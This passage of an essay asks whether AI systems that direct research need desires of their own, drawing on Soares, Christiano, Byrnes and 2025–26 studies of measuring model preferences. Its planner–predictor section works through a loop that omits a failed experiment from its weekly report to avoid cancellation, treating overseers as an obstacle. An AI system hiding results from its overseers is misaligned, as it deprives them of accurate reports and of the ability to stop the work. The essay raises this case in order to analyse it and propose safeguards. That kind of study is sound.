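Directing research takes many such choices in a row. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), the AI safety researcher Nate Soares argues that a system can't succeed at long tasks without behaving as if it wanted something. Long projects keep running into unforeseen obstacles, and a system that drifted towards a new target at each one would rarely reach its original one. He concludes that a system that reliably finishes long projects must keep turning back towards some target, and he calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense".

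Soares borrows an illustration from Eliezer Yudkowsky. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might start to say so if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. Soares makes no claim about what happens inside the system.

Suppose the team funds the study of the defended model. In the first month, the tool for reading the model's internal states doesn't work on it. Later another laboratory publishes half of the expected result, and then the company replaces the model. Each time, the director has to judge whether to repair the plan, change the question or stop. The team can't settle all these decisions beforehand. Even if each experiment had only three possible outcomes, a full plan for 20 experiments in a row would have to cover about 3.5 billion sequences of results, and the most important result might be one nobody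 had thought to list. Soares has made a similar point about biological experiments, where the right response to a surprise is often to rethink one's concepts.

*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* offers some indirect support for the idea that research needs wanting. The researchers suspected that qualities such as persistence and adaptability underlie success on long tasks, and they built simple tests of them. Scores on an adaptability test correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs. However, the correlation may only reflect that more capable models do better on most tests, and a model can adapt to obstacles while pursuing a goal set by its instructions.

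Soares adds that the target needn't be the one the designers intended. Humans evolved to behave as if they wanted as many descendants as possible. But they actually wanted food, warmth and friends, which had usually led to descendants, so they invented birth control. A research agent rewarded for successful projects might likewise come to steer towards results that look publishable.

### Answering which action would work

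Paul Christiano, who proposed the approval-directed agent, replied in the comments on the post that a system may be good at saying which action would produce the most X without wanting X. We can test this by asking it which action would produce the most of something else. If it answers equally well, it may just be good at predicting the consequences of actions.

A research team could use an adviser this way. After each setback, the team asks which experiment is most likely to explain why unfamiliar attacks succeed, and then runs it. The team can still revise its plan by asking again whenever something changes. If it instead asks which experiment would best show that the defence is safe to sell, the adviser's answers should change.

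Another commenter described training a system for such work by having a person review each hour of its actions and rate how good they look for an objective six months away. The system might then aim only for a good hourly rating, although the rater has the long-term objective in mind. Some readers doubted that such a system could match one that pursued the objective itself, and nobody in the discussion had evidence to settle this.

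Another reader similarly argued that someone can work out how to destroy the world without wanting to destroy it, because their aim may be only to answer a question. A defender of Soares replied that this changed the subject. Soares had asked whether a system could do long tasks without wanting anything at all, and he agrees that it needn't want the particular thing it works towards. The defender also doubted that an AI that answered hard questions well would have answering them as its main goal. But if a research adviser did have that goal, it would want something, as Soares's first claim requires, without favouring any of the projects.

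Christiano also objected that if the definition counts a model as wanting something because it suggests ways around obstacles when prompted, people can change what the model wants by changing the prompt. A want like that is hard to distinguish from a standard that people supply.

His reply is less convincing when the question turns out to be bad. Suppose the study shows that attacks succeed because of the software around the defended model and have little to do with the model's internal states. An adviser that answers only the question it was given will keep finding better ways to study those states. The team can prevent this by explaining why they asked, so that the adviser can also compare questions by how much their answers would help stop prompt injection. If that purpose doesn't cover a new situation, the adviser has to ask.

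A system can also persist at a task without trying to protect the task. One commenter's example is a chess program, which plans many moves ahead but does nothing to stop you from turning over the board. A research planner could work the same way, revising its plan after each result but not trying to save the project if the team cancelled it.

### Desire as whatever tips the choice

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, would say that such a planner has desires, because he defines them very broadly. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, he uses the word for everything that leads an agent to choose one option over another when it could do either and is considering both. This includes wanting to get out of debt, giving in to another cigarette and liking a song. He means an actual part of the mechanism, in a brain or a program, that scores how desirable a plan is, rather than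 as-if preferences. In his model the brain always takes the more desirable of two available plans, so someone who says she exercised without wanting to must have found a way of thinking about exercise that made it attractive. He calls this almost tautological.

By Byrnes's definition, a judge that ranks the attack-inventing project first has a desire, because something in it led it to write that answer and not another. But it was choosing between answers, so its desire was to give that one, and it might be indifferent to whether anyone carried out the project. A director chooses between actions, such as running a pilot and starting the full study, so it has desires about what to do next. The definition therefore makes it almost automatically true that directing research involves desire. But the team needs to know whose standard shapes that desire and whether the desire would survive new instructions,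 and the definition doesn't answer either question.

Byrnes's definition also makes instability weaker evidence against desires. He expects learned desires to be inconsistent, so a plan can look attractive when the agent thinks about it one way and unattractive when it thinks about it another way. The models in *TASTE* that changed their verdicts when Baig and colleagues hid the question could have desires in his sense, even though they weren't attached to either proposal.

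His account of learning is more informative for research. He pictures a learning system as an agent with desires, together with a "little demon" that edits those desires whenever the reward doesn't match how much the agent wanted what happened. The demon doesn't understand the world. It makes whatever the agent was thinking about at the time more or less desirable, so the agent usually doesn't end up wanting reward itself. An agent that learned from citations in this way might come to want fashionable methods instead of citations, because it was often thinking about such a method when the reward arrived.

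### Learning taste by choosing

Even if judging research needs no desire, a critic can argue that nobody acquires taste without making choices. Some writers on reinforcement learning defended a version of this argument in 2026, holding that training mainly strengthens the abilities a system uses to produce its own results. A child learns something about which questions are worth attacking when she picks, designs and carries out her own science project, but carrying out somebody else's teaches her only to carry out projects. Language models spend most of their training predicting text they had no part in choosing, and training them to act comes late, when it can change them less.

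An experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein seems to support the critic. They let one kitten walk round a chamber while a second rode in a small gondola, so both saw much the same things. Only the kitten that walked developed normal coordination between sight and movement. The one in the gondola didn't stretch out its paws when lowered towards a surface, or avoid visible drops. Manu Kapur found something similar in classrooms, where students who struggled with a problem before the teacher explained it did better on later problems than students who heard the explanation first.

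But both kittens presumably wanted to move. Only the walking kitten controlled its movement, so only it could learn how its own movements changed what it saw. Someone who only reads published papers also lacks information, since journals print few failed experiments and she never sees where her own hunches would have led. Choosing experiments would give her that information, even if she chose by a rule. A laboratory could pick an AI agent's experiments by lottery, or run those whose outcomes the agent was least sure of, and train the agent on all the results. The agent would learn which kinds of experiment give useful results without preferring any of them. A lottery would waste most of the budget, so the laboratory would do better to choose experiments by how much their results would help a team with known aims.

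Models have also learned something like taste without choosing anything. Tong and colleagues trained a judge model that had no influence on which papers researchers wrote or cited, but training made it better at predicting citations. A critic can reply that predicting citations isn't research taste, and that a judge trained this way will never form its own view of what matters.

The critic has a better point about how learning by choice changes a system. A system that succeeds over many long projects will probably have acquired habits of persisting, and perhaps a leaning towards the kinds of project that worked. If its designers want excellent taste and find that only this kind of training produces it, they may end up with a system that has standing preferences, even though its judgments could in principle do without them. They might avoid this by training a separate predictor on records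 of what such an agent tried and what happened. But the predictor would be closer to the kitten in the gondola, and it might judge badly in situations the agent had never entered.

### Disagreeing with the field

The critic's deeper claim is that people with the greatest taste can disagree with what everyone else believes. Einstein is the usual example. Maxwell's equations gave light a definite speed, which seemed to contradict the principle that the laws of physics are the same for all observers moving at constant velocity. Einstein kept both and gave up the idea that time is the same for everyone, which had seemed more certain than either.

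A model trained to predict what physicists valued in 1905 would probably have ranked Einstein's proposal low. A model trained to predict what they would later value might have ranked it high, but only if it also predicted that the theory would solve their problems and pass their tests. Similarly, predicting in the 1990s that researchers would one day value Geoffrey Hinton's work on deep learning required predicting that the methods would work. Forecasting opinion in the distant future therefore depends heavily on forecasting results. Such a forecaster would still rank a wrong idea high if the idea was going to be fashionable.

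A model that predicts results directly doesn't need anyone's opinion. Suppose the field gives an approach a 2% chance of success and the model gives it 30%. If success would be worth 100, the approach has an expected value of 2 by the field's estimate and 30 by the model's. The model can therefore recommend an idea that almost everyone rejects. But it needs good evidence for the 30%, and current models are weakest far from their training data, where a revolutionary idea would be. The forecaster trained on leaderboards for language tasks lost its advantage when the researchers applied it to speech synthesis, which is much closer to its training data than relativity was to the physics of 1905.

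Predicting results also leaves Polanyi's problem unsolved, because a system could accurately forecast the effect of commas on attacks whether or not that effect was interesting. But some of what makes a result interesting can be predicted, such as how many other problems it would help solve. Einstein's physics was new, yet people who had never thought of giving up universal time could value it because it answered questions they already had.

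Originality is harder to get from other people's preferences when it means proposing a new aim, such as that safety researchers should care about a kind of harm none of them has considered. A model without preferences of its own could still propose that aim if it predicted that they would care about the harm once they understood it. If nobody would value the aim even on reflection, it is hard to see why proposing it would show good taste, however much the proposer wanted it.

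Holding on to an unpopular idea may not require passion either. Suppose a physicist is 95% sure of a principle and sees an experimental result that would be four times as likely if the principle were false. Her odds fall from 19 to 1 to 4.75 to 1, so she is still about 83% sure. She can reasonably keep the principle and look for a mistake elsewhere, as Polanyi says good scientists often do. She may need stubbornness to keep going through ten years of her colleagues' doubts, but a program can continue without it as long as someone pays for the computing time.

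### A planner, a predictor and a supplied standard

Engineers could try to combine these abilities in a loop. A language model proposes next steps, a second model predicts how likely each is to succeed, and the team supplies the value of success and the cost of a week's work. A short program picks the step with the highest expected value after costs, runs it, and gives the result to both models before the next round.

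Suppose the team assigns a value of 100 to an explanation of why unfamiliar attacks succeed, and a value of 2 to a week's work. The planner proposes three steps: reading the defended model's internal states with an existing tool (a 30% chance of success in 8 weeks), training a small copy of the model for comparison (25% in 6 weeks), and searching customers' logs for patterns (10% in 2 weeks). After two weeks the tool fails, and the predictor lowers the first step's chance of success to 5%, with 6 weeks still to go.

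| Next step | Value at the start | Value after the tool fails | Value if the team then lowers the worth of an explanation to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the internal states | 14 | −7 | −11 |
| Train a small copy | 13 | 13 | −7 |
| Search the logs | 6 | 6 | −2 |

The loop starts with the internal states and switches to the small copy when the tool fails. It works around obstacles like this as long as the team's standard stays the same. If the team changes its standard and decides that an explanation is worth only 20, every step would use resources worth more than its likely result, so the loop gives up the project.

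It is still unclear whether such a loop could direct research as well as a good scientist. In Kanke's study, strong models ranked their own experiments poorly when they had to supply most of the standard themselves. The planner would have to pick out promising ideas, as Poincaré's filter does. The team would have to judge the value of results nobody had imagined yet, so the loop would often need to return to the team with questions.

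No part of the loop seems to want the explanation. The planner would propose steps towards a different goal if someone asked it to, the predictor only estimates chances, and the number 100 is a line in a file. Yet when the first route to the explanation failed, the loop as a whole steered towards it by another, which is a modest case of wanting in Soares's sense and comes close to desire on the action-based theory. Companies may be similar, since they can pursue plans for decades while most employees think about this week's work. A commenter on Soares's post used companies as an example of long-term success without long-term wanting, and another replied that employees do want to satisfy their bosses. It isn't obvious that any part of the loop wants even that much.

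We can reasonably say that the loop has a preference while it runs, and that the preference comes from the team, as the shopper's purchases come from his wife's list. The critic is therefore partly right, because research doesn't get done unless something pushes towards a result. But that push can come from how the parts are arranged, so the component that judges the ideas doesn't need to supply it.

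A loop made of neutral parts can still work against the team. Suppose there is an even chance that the team will cancel the project if it hears that the tool failed. Training the small copy is worth 13 if the project continues and nothing if the team cancels it, so reporting the failure has an expected value of 6.5. If the planner proposes leaving the failure out of the weekly report, the program will calculate a value of 13 for that option and choose it. Soares warns that a system good at getting around obstacles may treat the people trying to stop it as one more obstacle. This loop does so even though no part of it has a preference against being stopped.

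The team could limit the planner to proposing experiments, or attach a large penalty to misleading reports. A reviewer of Soares's post noted that an AI could want both to finish a long task and to act with integrity, and that integrity could take priority when the two conflict. The penalty would have a similar effect, but only for the kinds of deception the team had thought of. Christiano's approval-directed approach would cover more kinds, because the team would disapprove of the omission if they knew about it.

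## Testing whether a judging model has preferences of its own

The research loop in the last section left a failed experiment out of its report, and anyone could find the cause by reading a few lines of its program. Reading the code of a language model that ranks research proposals won't show whether it has preferences, so researchers have to infer this from its choices, how well it performs when given different goals, and its internal activity.

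### Turning choices into numbers

The usual method is to have a model choose repeatedly between two options. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues developed it in *Utility Engineering* (2025), where the options were possible states of the world, such as a policy taking effect or a number of lives being saved. The experimenter varies the order of the options, because models often favour an option for where it appears, and records how often the model chooses each one.

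A statistical program then gives each option a utility, a number for how strongly the model favours it. One common version, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, assumes that a valuation wobbles from one occasion to the next. Each option has an average utility μ and a spread σ, and the model picks A over B with probability

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the function that turns a gap into a probability using the bell curve. Suppose saving 60 pandas has an average of 1.0 and a spread of 0.6, and a new bicycle lane has an average of 0.4 and a spread of 0.8. The gap is 0.6 and the square root is 1, so the model should pick the pandas about 73% of the time. The program adjusts all the numbers until its predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Engineers fit a reward model in much the same way, except that there the choices come from people.

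If a model's choices form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A, no set of numbers assigned to the options can reproduce them. Mazeika and colleagues found that such numbers fitted language models' choices well, and larger models' choices better, and concluded that value systems emerge in language models as they grow.

Yujun Zhou and a collaborator repeated the procedure on a range of recent models for *Do LLMs Have Desires?* (2026). Most of the rankings were unsurprising. The models preferred saving more lives to saving fewer, and valued an elephant's life above a cockroach's. But they also valued people from sub-Saharan Africa well above Western Europeans, and atheists and Muslims well above Christians, which presumably no developer intended.

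A good fit doesn't show that a model would act on such rankings, though it would matter a great deal if it did. In *Do bots feel bad?*, Williams (2026) borrows Chandra Sripada's distinction between values that reflect choices and values that generate them. A fitted utility function only has to reflect choices, so it shows only an as-if preference.

### Whether a model works for what it prefers

People show what they want partly by working for it, so Zhou and a collaborator offered the options as prizes. They first needed tasks that a model does better or worse depending on its prompt. Urging the models to do their best didn't raise their scores on standard tests of science, mathematics and coding, but it did improve four kinds of writing: persuasive essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese into English.

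The experimenters told each model that it was entering a competition and that, if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular project, such as one expected to save 60 giant pandas. The project came from either the top third or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. Three language models then compared the two entries, and the experimenters kept only the pairs on which all three agreed. They also tracked 59 features of the texts, such as length and the use of rare words, and counted how many moved in the direction the judges liked, which about half would do by chance.

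| Change to the prompt | Effect on the judges' verdicts | Features that moved the way the judges liked |
|---|---|---|
| Urging the model to try as hard as it can | Better on all four tasks | 88.1% |
| Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" | Better on essays and grant abstracts | 66.1% |
| Offering a prize the model ranked high | No reliable improvement on any task | 52.5% |
| Offering a harmful prize, such as funding for bioweapons | Worse overall | 40.7% |

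None of the seven models reliably wrote better for a prize it preferred. A weak effect might still have appeared as more wins when the gap in utility was larger, but the fitted slope was 0.0040 (95% confidence interval −0.0123 to 0.0203), which is consistent with no trend. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 people didn't produce better writing than no prize. The results were similar when the wording changed and when the models could reason before answering.

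Zhou and the collaborator think we should assume the models lack desires until someone finds evidence otherwise, though they don't claim to have proved it. That seems right for the preferences that paired choices bring out. A model that ranks pandas above bicycle lanes but does nothing extra for pandas has at most an opinion about them.

The results with harmful prizes are harder to dismiss. The models wrote worse entries when winning would help to fund bioweapons, so they were responding to what would happen afterwards. The experimenters suggest that developers had trained the models to treat such outcomes as harmful, but a trained response could still be a preference, since people also learn many of their aversions from others. The more important question is whether the models wanted to stop the funding or had a habit of half-refusing any request that mentions bioweapons. An experimenter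 could test this by having the sponsor fund the project only if the entry loses. A model that wanted to prevent the funding would then write its best essay, while a model with the habit would still write a poor one.

### Invented sponsors and a missing comparison

One reader objected that the models could probably tell the sponsors were invented. The reply was that harmful prizes changed the writing even though they appeared in the same prompts, and that the models' written reasoning seldom showed suspicion. This answers only part of the objection. A model that thought the contest was fictional might ignore the panda prize and still treat the bioweapons prize as a warning about the person asking. The prompts also told the models to focus solely on the essay topic, so a model following instructions had a reason to disregard the prize.

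Another reader asked how people would behave in the same contest. Nobody has tested this, and the experimenters said a human comparison was beyond their budget. The comparison matters because a professional writer who always does her best would also show no effect, and we wouldn't conclude that she doesn't care about pandas. The models weren't quite like her, though, because they wrote better when urged to try harder.

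A third reader cited contrary evidence from *Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026), which asked five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do various tasks. The ratings were stable, with an average correlation of 0.88 between two rounds. In separate sessions, the models had to choose one of two tasks and do it. When a model chose the same task both times, it had rated that task 12 points higher than the other on average. Higher ratings also correlated with better work, as judged by a language model (0.33 to 0.41).

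Zhou's collaborator pointed out that their own experiment kept the task the same and varied only the prize, whereas a model that rates how much it would like to do a task may be predicting how well it would do it. The ratings give this some support. When Nahum and colleagues asked the models to break down their motivation, the group of answers about interest, challenge and value had a correlation of 0.66 with the group about mastery and fear of failure. A model that gives a low rating to counting from one to a billion may expect to fail, in which case it would do badly whatever it wanted.

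In both experiments, models responded to messages about effort but didn't reliably work better for a reward. Nahum and colleagues also added short messages to the tasks. Promising $1,000 for success made models more likely to choose a task, but encouraging messages didn't consistently improve their work. Telling them the task was too hard and there was no point in trying made their work worse, though that message comes close to an instruction not to try.

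Nahum and colleagues' results still matter for research agents, because an agent that picks its own experiments may favor those it expects to do well on. Its choices could then look like taste when they partly reflect a forecast of its own performance.

### A preference signal inside the model

We can't tell from a model's choices whether an internal state produced them. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for such a state in two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They had each model repeatedly choose which of two tasks to carry out, drawing the tasks from a pool of 6,000, and used the choices to fit a utility to each task. They then trained a linear probe, a simple formula applied to a model's internal activity, to predict each task's utility as the model read the task. On tasks not used in training, the probe's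 predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

Gilg and colleagues also changed the activity directly. Adding the probe's pattern while Gemma read one task, and subtracting it while Gemma read the other, moved the chance of choosing the first task from about 1% to about 99% over the range they tested. A random pattern of the same size had no effect. This is better evidence of a preference than choices alone, because it shows that the pattern can produce a choice. But Williams notes that removing the pattern left Gemma's ordinary choices almost unchanged and that the same intervention didn't work on Qwen, so Gilg and colleagues have probably found only part of the mechanism.

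The signal was also easy to redirect. When Gilg and colleagues told Gemma to play an evil character, the signal scored harmful tasks above harmless ones, the reverse of its usual ordering. A sentence such as "you adore cheese" raised the scores of tasks about cheese, and across many such sentences the probe closely predicted how Gemma's choices changed (a correlation of about 0.95). The researchers found no clear sign of a single set of preferences underlying all the characters Gemma played.

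This looks more like a mechanism for acting on whatever preferences the current role requires than a fixed set of its own. If it works the same way for research proposals, a rubric might redirect it as easily as the sentence about cheese did, but Gilg and colleagues didn't test that. Their probe also separated true statements from false ones, so it seems to detect something broader than which task a model would choose.

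### Rejecting the researchers' direction

Trehan and Chopra's study comes closer to research taste, because its models had to choose between the next step that a project's authors had recommended and one borrowed from a similar paper. Across eight models, which saw each of the 80 pairs in both orders, Trehan and Chopra found that

- the model chose the authors' direction both times in 45.0% to 67.5% of pairs;
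- the model rejected it both times in 15.0% to 36.2% of pairs;
- the model's choice changed with the order in 12.5% to 28.7% of pairs.

A model that guessed would score 25%, 25% and 50%, so the models were judging the content of the options, at least most of the time. They often rejected the same directions. In 24 of the 80 pairs, at least four models turned down the authors' choice, and in three pairs all eight did. In several of these pairs, the models that turned it down chose to test a method at a larger scale or in more settings, while the authors had wanted to change the method or apply it. Trehan and Chopra don't treat this as a measured preference, because they didn't adjust for how often each kind of option was available.

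But agreement with the authors isn't a mark of quality. Ten people, most with a bachelor's degree and a few years' experience of machine learning, tried 23 of the pairs and chose the authors' direction in 61% of their 95 answers. They saw each pair in only one order, so their figure isn't directly comparable with the models', but it suggests the authors' choice often wasn't obvious.

Trehan and Chopra then asked which direction the project's own researchers would choose, and were able to rerun the test with this question on seven of the models. Those models had rejected the researchers' direction 157 times. They rejected it again in 114 of those cases, gave answers that depended on the order of the options in 32, and switched to the researchers' direction in 11.

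The first section left two explanations open. The models' own preferences may have influenced their predictions, much as people tend to assume others share their opinions, or the models may simply have made a prediction error in answering both questions.

Most of the evidence fits the plain-error explanation better. Asking about the researchers reversed 7.0% of the rejections, about the same as the 7.1% reversed when Trehan and Chopra left out the research goal. But a model whose own ranking had thoroughly distorted its picture of the researchers would produce the same result.

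GPT-5.2 Pro looks different, since five of its 24 rejections reversed under the prediction question, compared with at most one under any other rewording. Claude Opus 4.5 reversed three of 21. In one of those cases, a system for scientific work sent requests to the right agent 90% of the time. Opus 4.5 first recommended making long tasks more reliable, because ten steps at 90% succeed only about 35% of the time. When asked what the researchers would do, it noticed that they had reported a weak component with 75% accuracy, and correctly predicted that they would improve the software coordinating the agents. So Opus 4.5 could sometimes weigh the same facts differently for a different judge. But these counts are very small, and the written reasoning may not be what produced the answers.

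Even "error" may be the wrong word, because the authors had never turned down the borrowed direction and may never have thought of it. Some might have preferred it to their own. Trehan and Chopra also reran only the rejections, so nobody knows whether the prediction question would have made models abandon the authors' direction in pairs where they had first agreed with it. To tell leakage from error, an experimenter would need recorded choices between the two options from researchers whose standards differed from the model's.

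### Philosophers on what current models want

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *AI Wellbeing* that existing language agents, which combine a language model with a memory and a program for making plans, already have desires. Their main example is a simulated town whose inhabitants are language agents. One agent's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and it went round town inviting the others and asking what they would like to do there.

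Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that nearly all the main theories of desire would count the agent's goal of bringing about the party as a desire. The agent is disposed to make the party happen, its behaviour is hard to explain without the goal, and a sentence describing the goal is stored in its memory and helps to cause its behaviour. The exceptions include theories that tie desire to feelings of pleasure and theories that require a mind organised like a human one.

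The argument is persuasive on its own terms, but a programmer gave the agent the goal of throwing a party. If the programmer deleted that goal and any memories that mentioned it, nothing obvious would lead the agent to plan another party. A research agent with "you desire that the attack-inventing project succeeds" in its memory might count as wanting the project to succeed in the same way, and a team could prevent this by leaving that sentence out.

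Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious about language models. They think there is strong evidence that the models represent the world, but whether they have beliefs and desires remains open, because that depends on stable dispositions to act. Coding agents that break a goal into steps and revise failed plans are the most promising cases. But users set the agents' goals, a new session usually starts without memories of the last, and the agents' behaviour may come from competing influences, including training and the prompt, rather than a unified set of aims.

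Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious problem and suggest two possible replies. Perhaps each conversation creates a separate agent with its own desires. An agent reviewing research would then have preferences that lasted only for that conversation, not standing preferences. Or perhaps a stable aim, such as pleasing the user, explains the varied behaviour. That aim wouldn't favour any proposal until the user showed a liking for one, and then it would be a good reason to distrust the model's verdict.

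Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman address the same question in *What does ChatGPT want?* (2026), a guide for interpretationists. If a model chooses an option but won't work for it, an interpretationist should count that heavily against the claim that the model wants it, because the supposed desire would explain very little beyond the model's answers to questions.

Williams argues that existing experiments don't separate valence, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a state, from preferences, beliefs about value, or role-play. For example, Ren and colleagues gave models a function that ended a conversation, and models tended to use it more in the kinds of conversation they rated as making them less happy. The models may have been escaping something unpleasant, but a model that had learned which topics were inappropriate might also end those conversations and call them sad without finding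 them unpleasant.

Williams's point about role-play draws on work at Anthropic by Sofroniew and colleagues, who found patterns of activity in a model that corresponded to particular emotions. The same patterns appeared whether the emotion belonged to the model's own character, the user or somebody in a story. He suggests that these patterns may be closer to beliefs about how a character feels than to feelings.

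Research judgments are similarly hard to interpret. A model that picks the attack-inventing project may want someone to carry it out, may judge it better by a standard learned in training, or may be playing an assistant who would recommend it. To detect role-play, Williams proposes pushing a model towards different characters, such as a philosopher or an estate agent, and checking whether its apparent pleasures change. Gilg and colleagues found that preferences did change with the character. But some philosophers hold that mental states belong to the characters, not to the underlying model. On that view, each character could have real preferences, even if they differ from those of other characters.

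### Changing whose standard applies

An experimenter can find out whether a preference interferes with judgment without settling who or what would have the preference. Suppose a team collects 150 pairs of research proposals, each with one safe, incremental proposal and one ambitious, risky one. It recruits a cautious funder and a bold funder, who make opposite choices on every pair, and writes down the standard that each one uses. In separate conversations, a model then does three things:

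1. It picks the better proposal in each pair without any standard.
2. It predicts which proposal each funder would pick.
3. It judges on each funder's behalf, using that funder's standard.

Because the funders always disagree, the model's own favourite in each pair matches one funder's choice and conflicts with the other's. Suppose that when the model judges for a funder, it picks that funder's choice 90% of the time if the choice is also its own favourite, and 60% of the time if it isn't. The gap suggests that the model's own ranking influences its verdicts. Harder pairs can't explain the gap, because every pair appears once on each side of the comparison. Misreading a proposal can't explain it either. If the model mistook the risky proposal for the safe one, it would get both funders' choices wrong, which would add one error to each side.

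Comparing the verdicts with the predictions then helps to locate the problem.

| When predicting the funders | When judging for them | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accurate | The verdicts follow the supplied standard |
| Equally inaccurate for favourites and others | The same | The model misunderstands the proposals or the standards |
| Less accurate when a funder rejects its favourite | The same | The model's own ranking distorts its picture of the funders |
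| Accurate | Less accurate when a funder rejects its favourite | The model can tell what the funder wants but departs from it |

The third row is leakage, which Trehan and Chopra couldn't confirm or rule out from their data. The last row would be the best sign of a preference. With 150 pairs, the team would have a good chance of detecting a gap of about 15 percentage points, such as 75% against 60%, but could easily miss a smaller one.

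Even the pattern in the last row could come from a habit, such as praising ambition whoever is asking, so the team should also test whether the model does better work when its favourite project benefits. The team could borrow the competition from *Do LLMs Have Desires?* and make funding for the favourite, or for its rival, depend on an essay the model writes about an unrelated subject. It would need to include the version that urges the model to try harder, to check that the quality of the essays can change. If the model wrote better for its favourite, and kept favouring it in new conversations and under other roles, it would show most of the signs of a standing preference listed earlier in the tests for telling beliefs from desires. The results so far suggest that current models wouldn't do this for a harmless project.

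The team could also use Gilg and colleagues' method to look inside the model. They could train a probe on the model's unprompted choices and read it while the model judged for the funder who disagreed. If the signal changed with the verdict, the new standard would have affected the mechanism that helps produce choices. If the signal still pointed to the old proposal when the written verdict did not, the model might be following instructions against a preference. Or the probe might only be detecting how ambitious each proposal was. Gilg and colleagues guarded against this kind of mistake by training a second probe on a separate program that encodes only the content of a text, and the team would need a similar check.

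Some verdicts probably shouldn't follow the standard. A funder might want the most destructive attack tool for its own sake, and a developer would hope the model refuses to help choose one. If the model also wrote worse for that funder, as Zhou and the collaborator's models did for harmful prizes, it might have a standing preference against harm and still be neutral between cautious and bold research. The team should report results separately for each kind of proposal, since an average could hide a strong aversion to a few of them.

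The team would also have to choose proposals that the model understands well enough to predict the funders' choices. The models that Baig and colleagues tested predicted researchers' choices barely better than chance on average. When a model predicts that poorly, a verdict that fails to follow the standard is almost no evidence of what the model prefers. The team would do best to start with pairs that differ in plain ways, such as cost, risk and time, and could move on to subtler differences in importance as the models' predictions improved.
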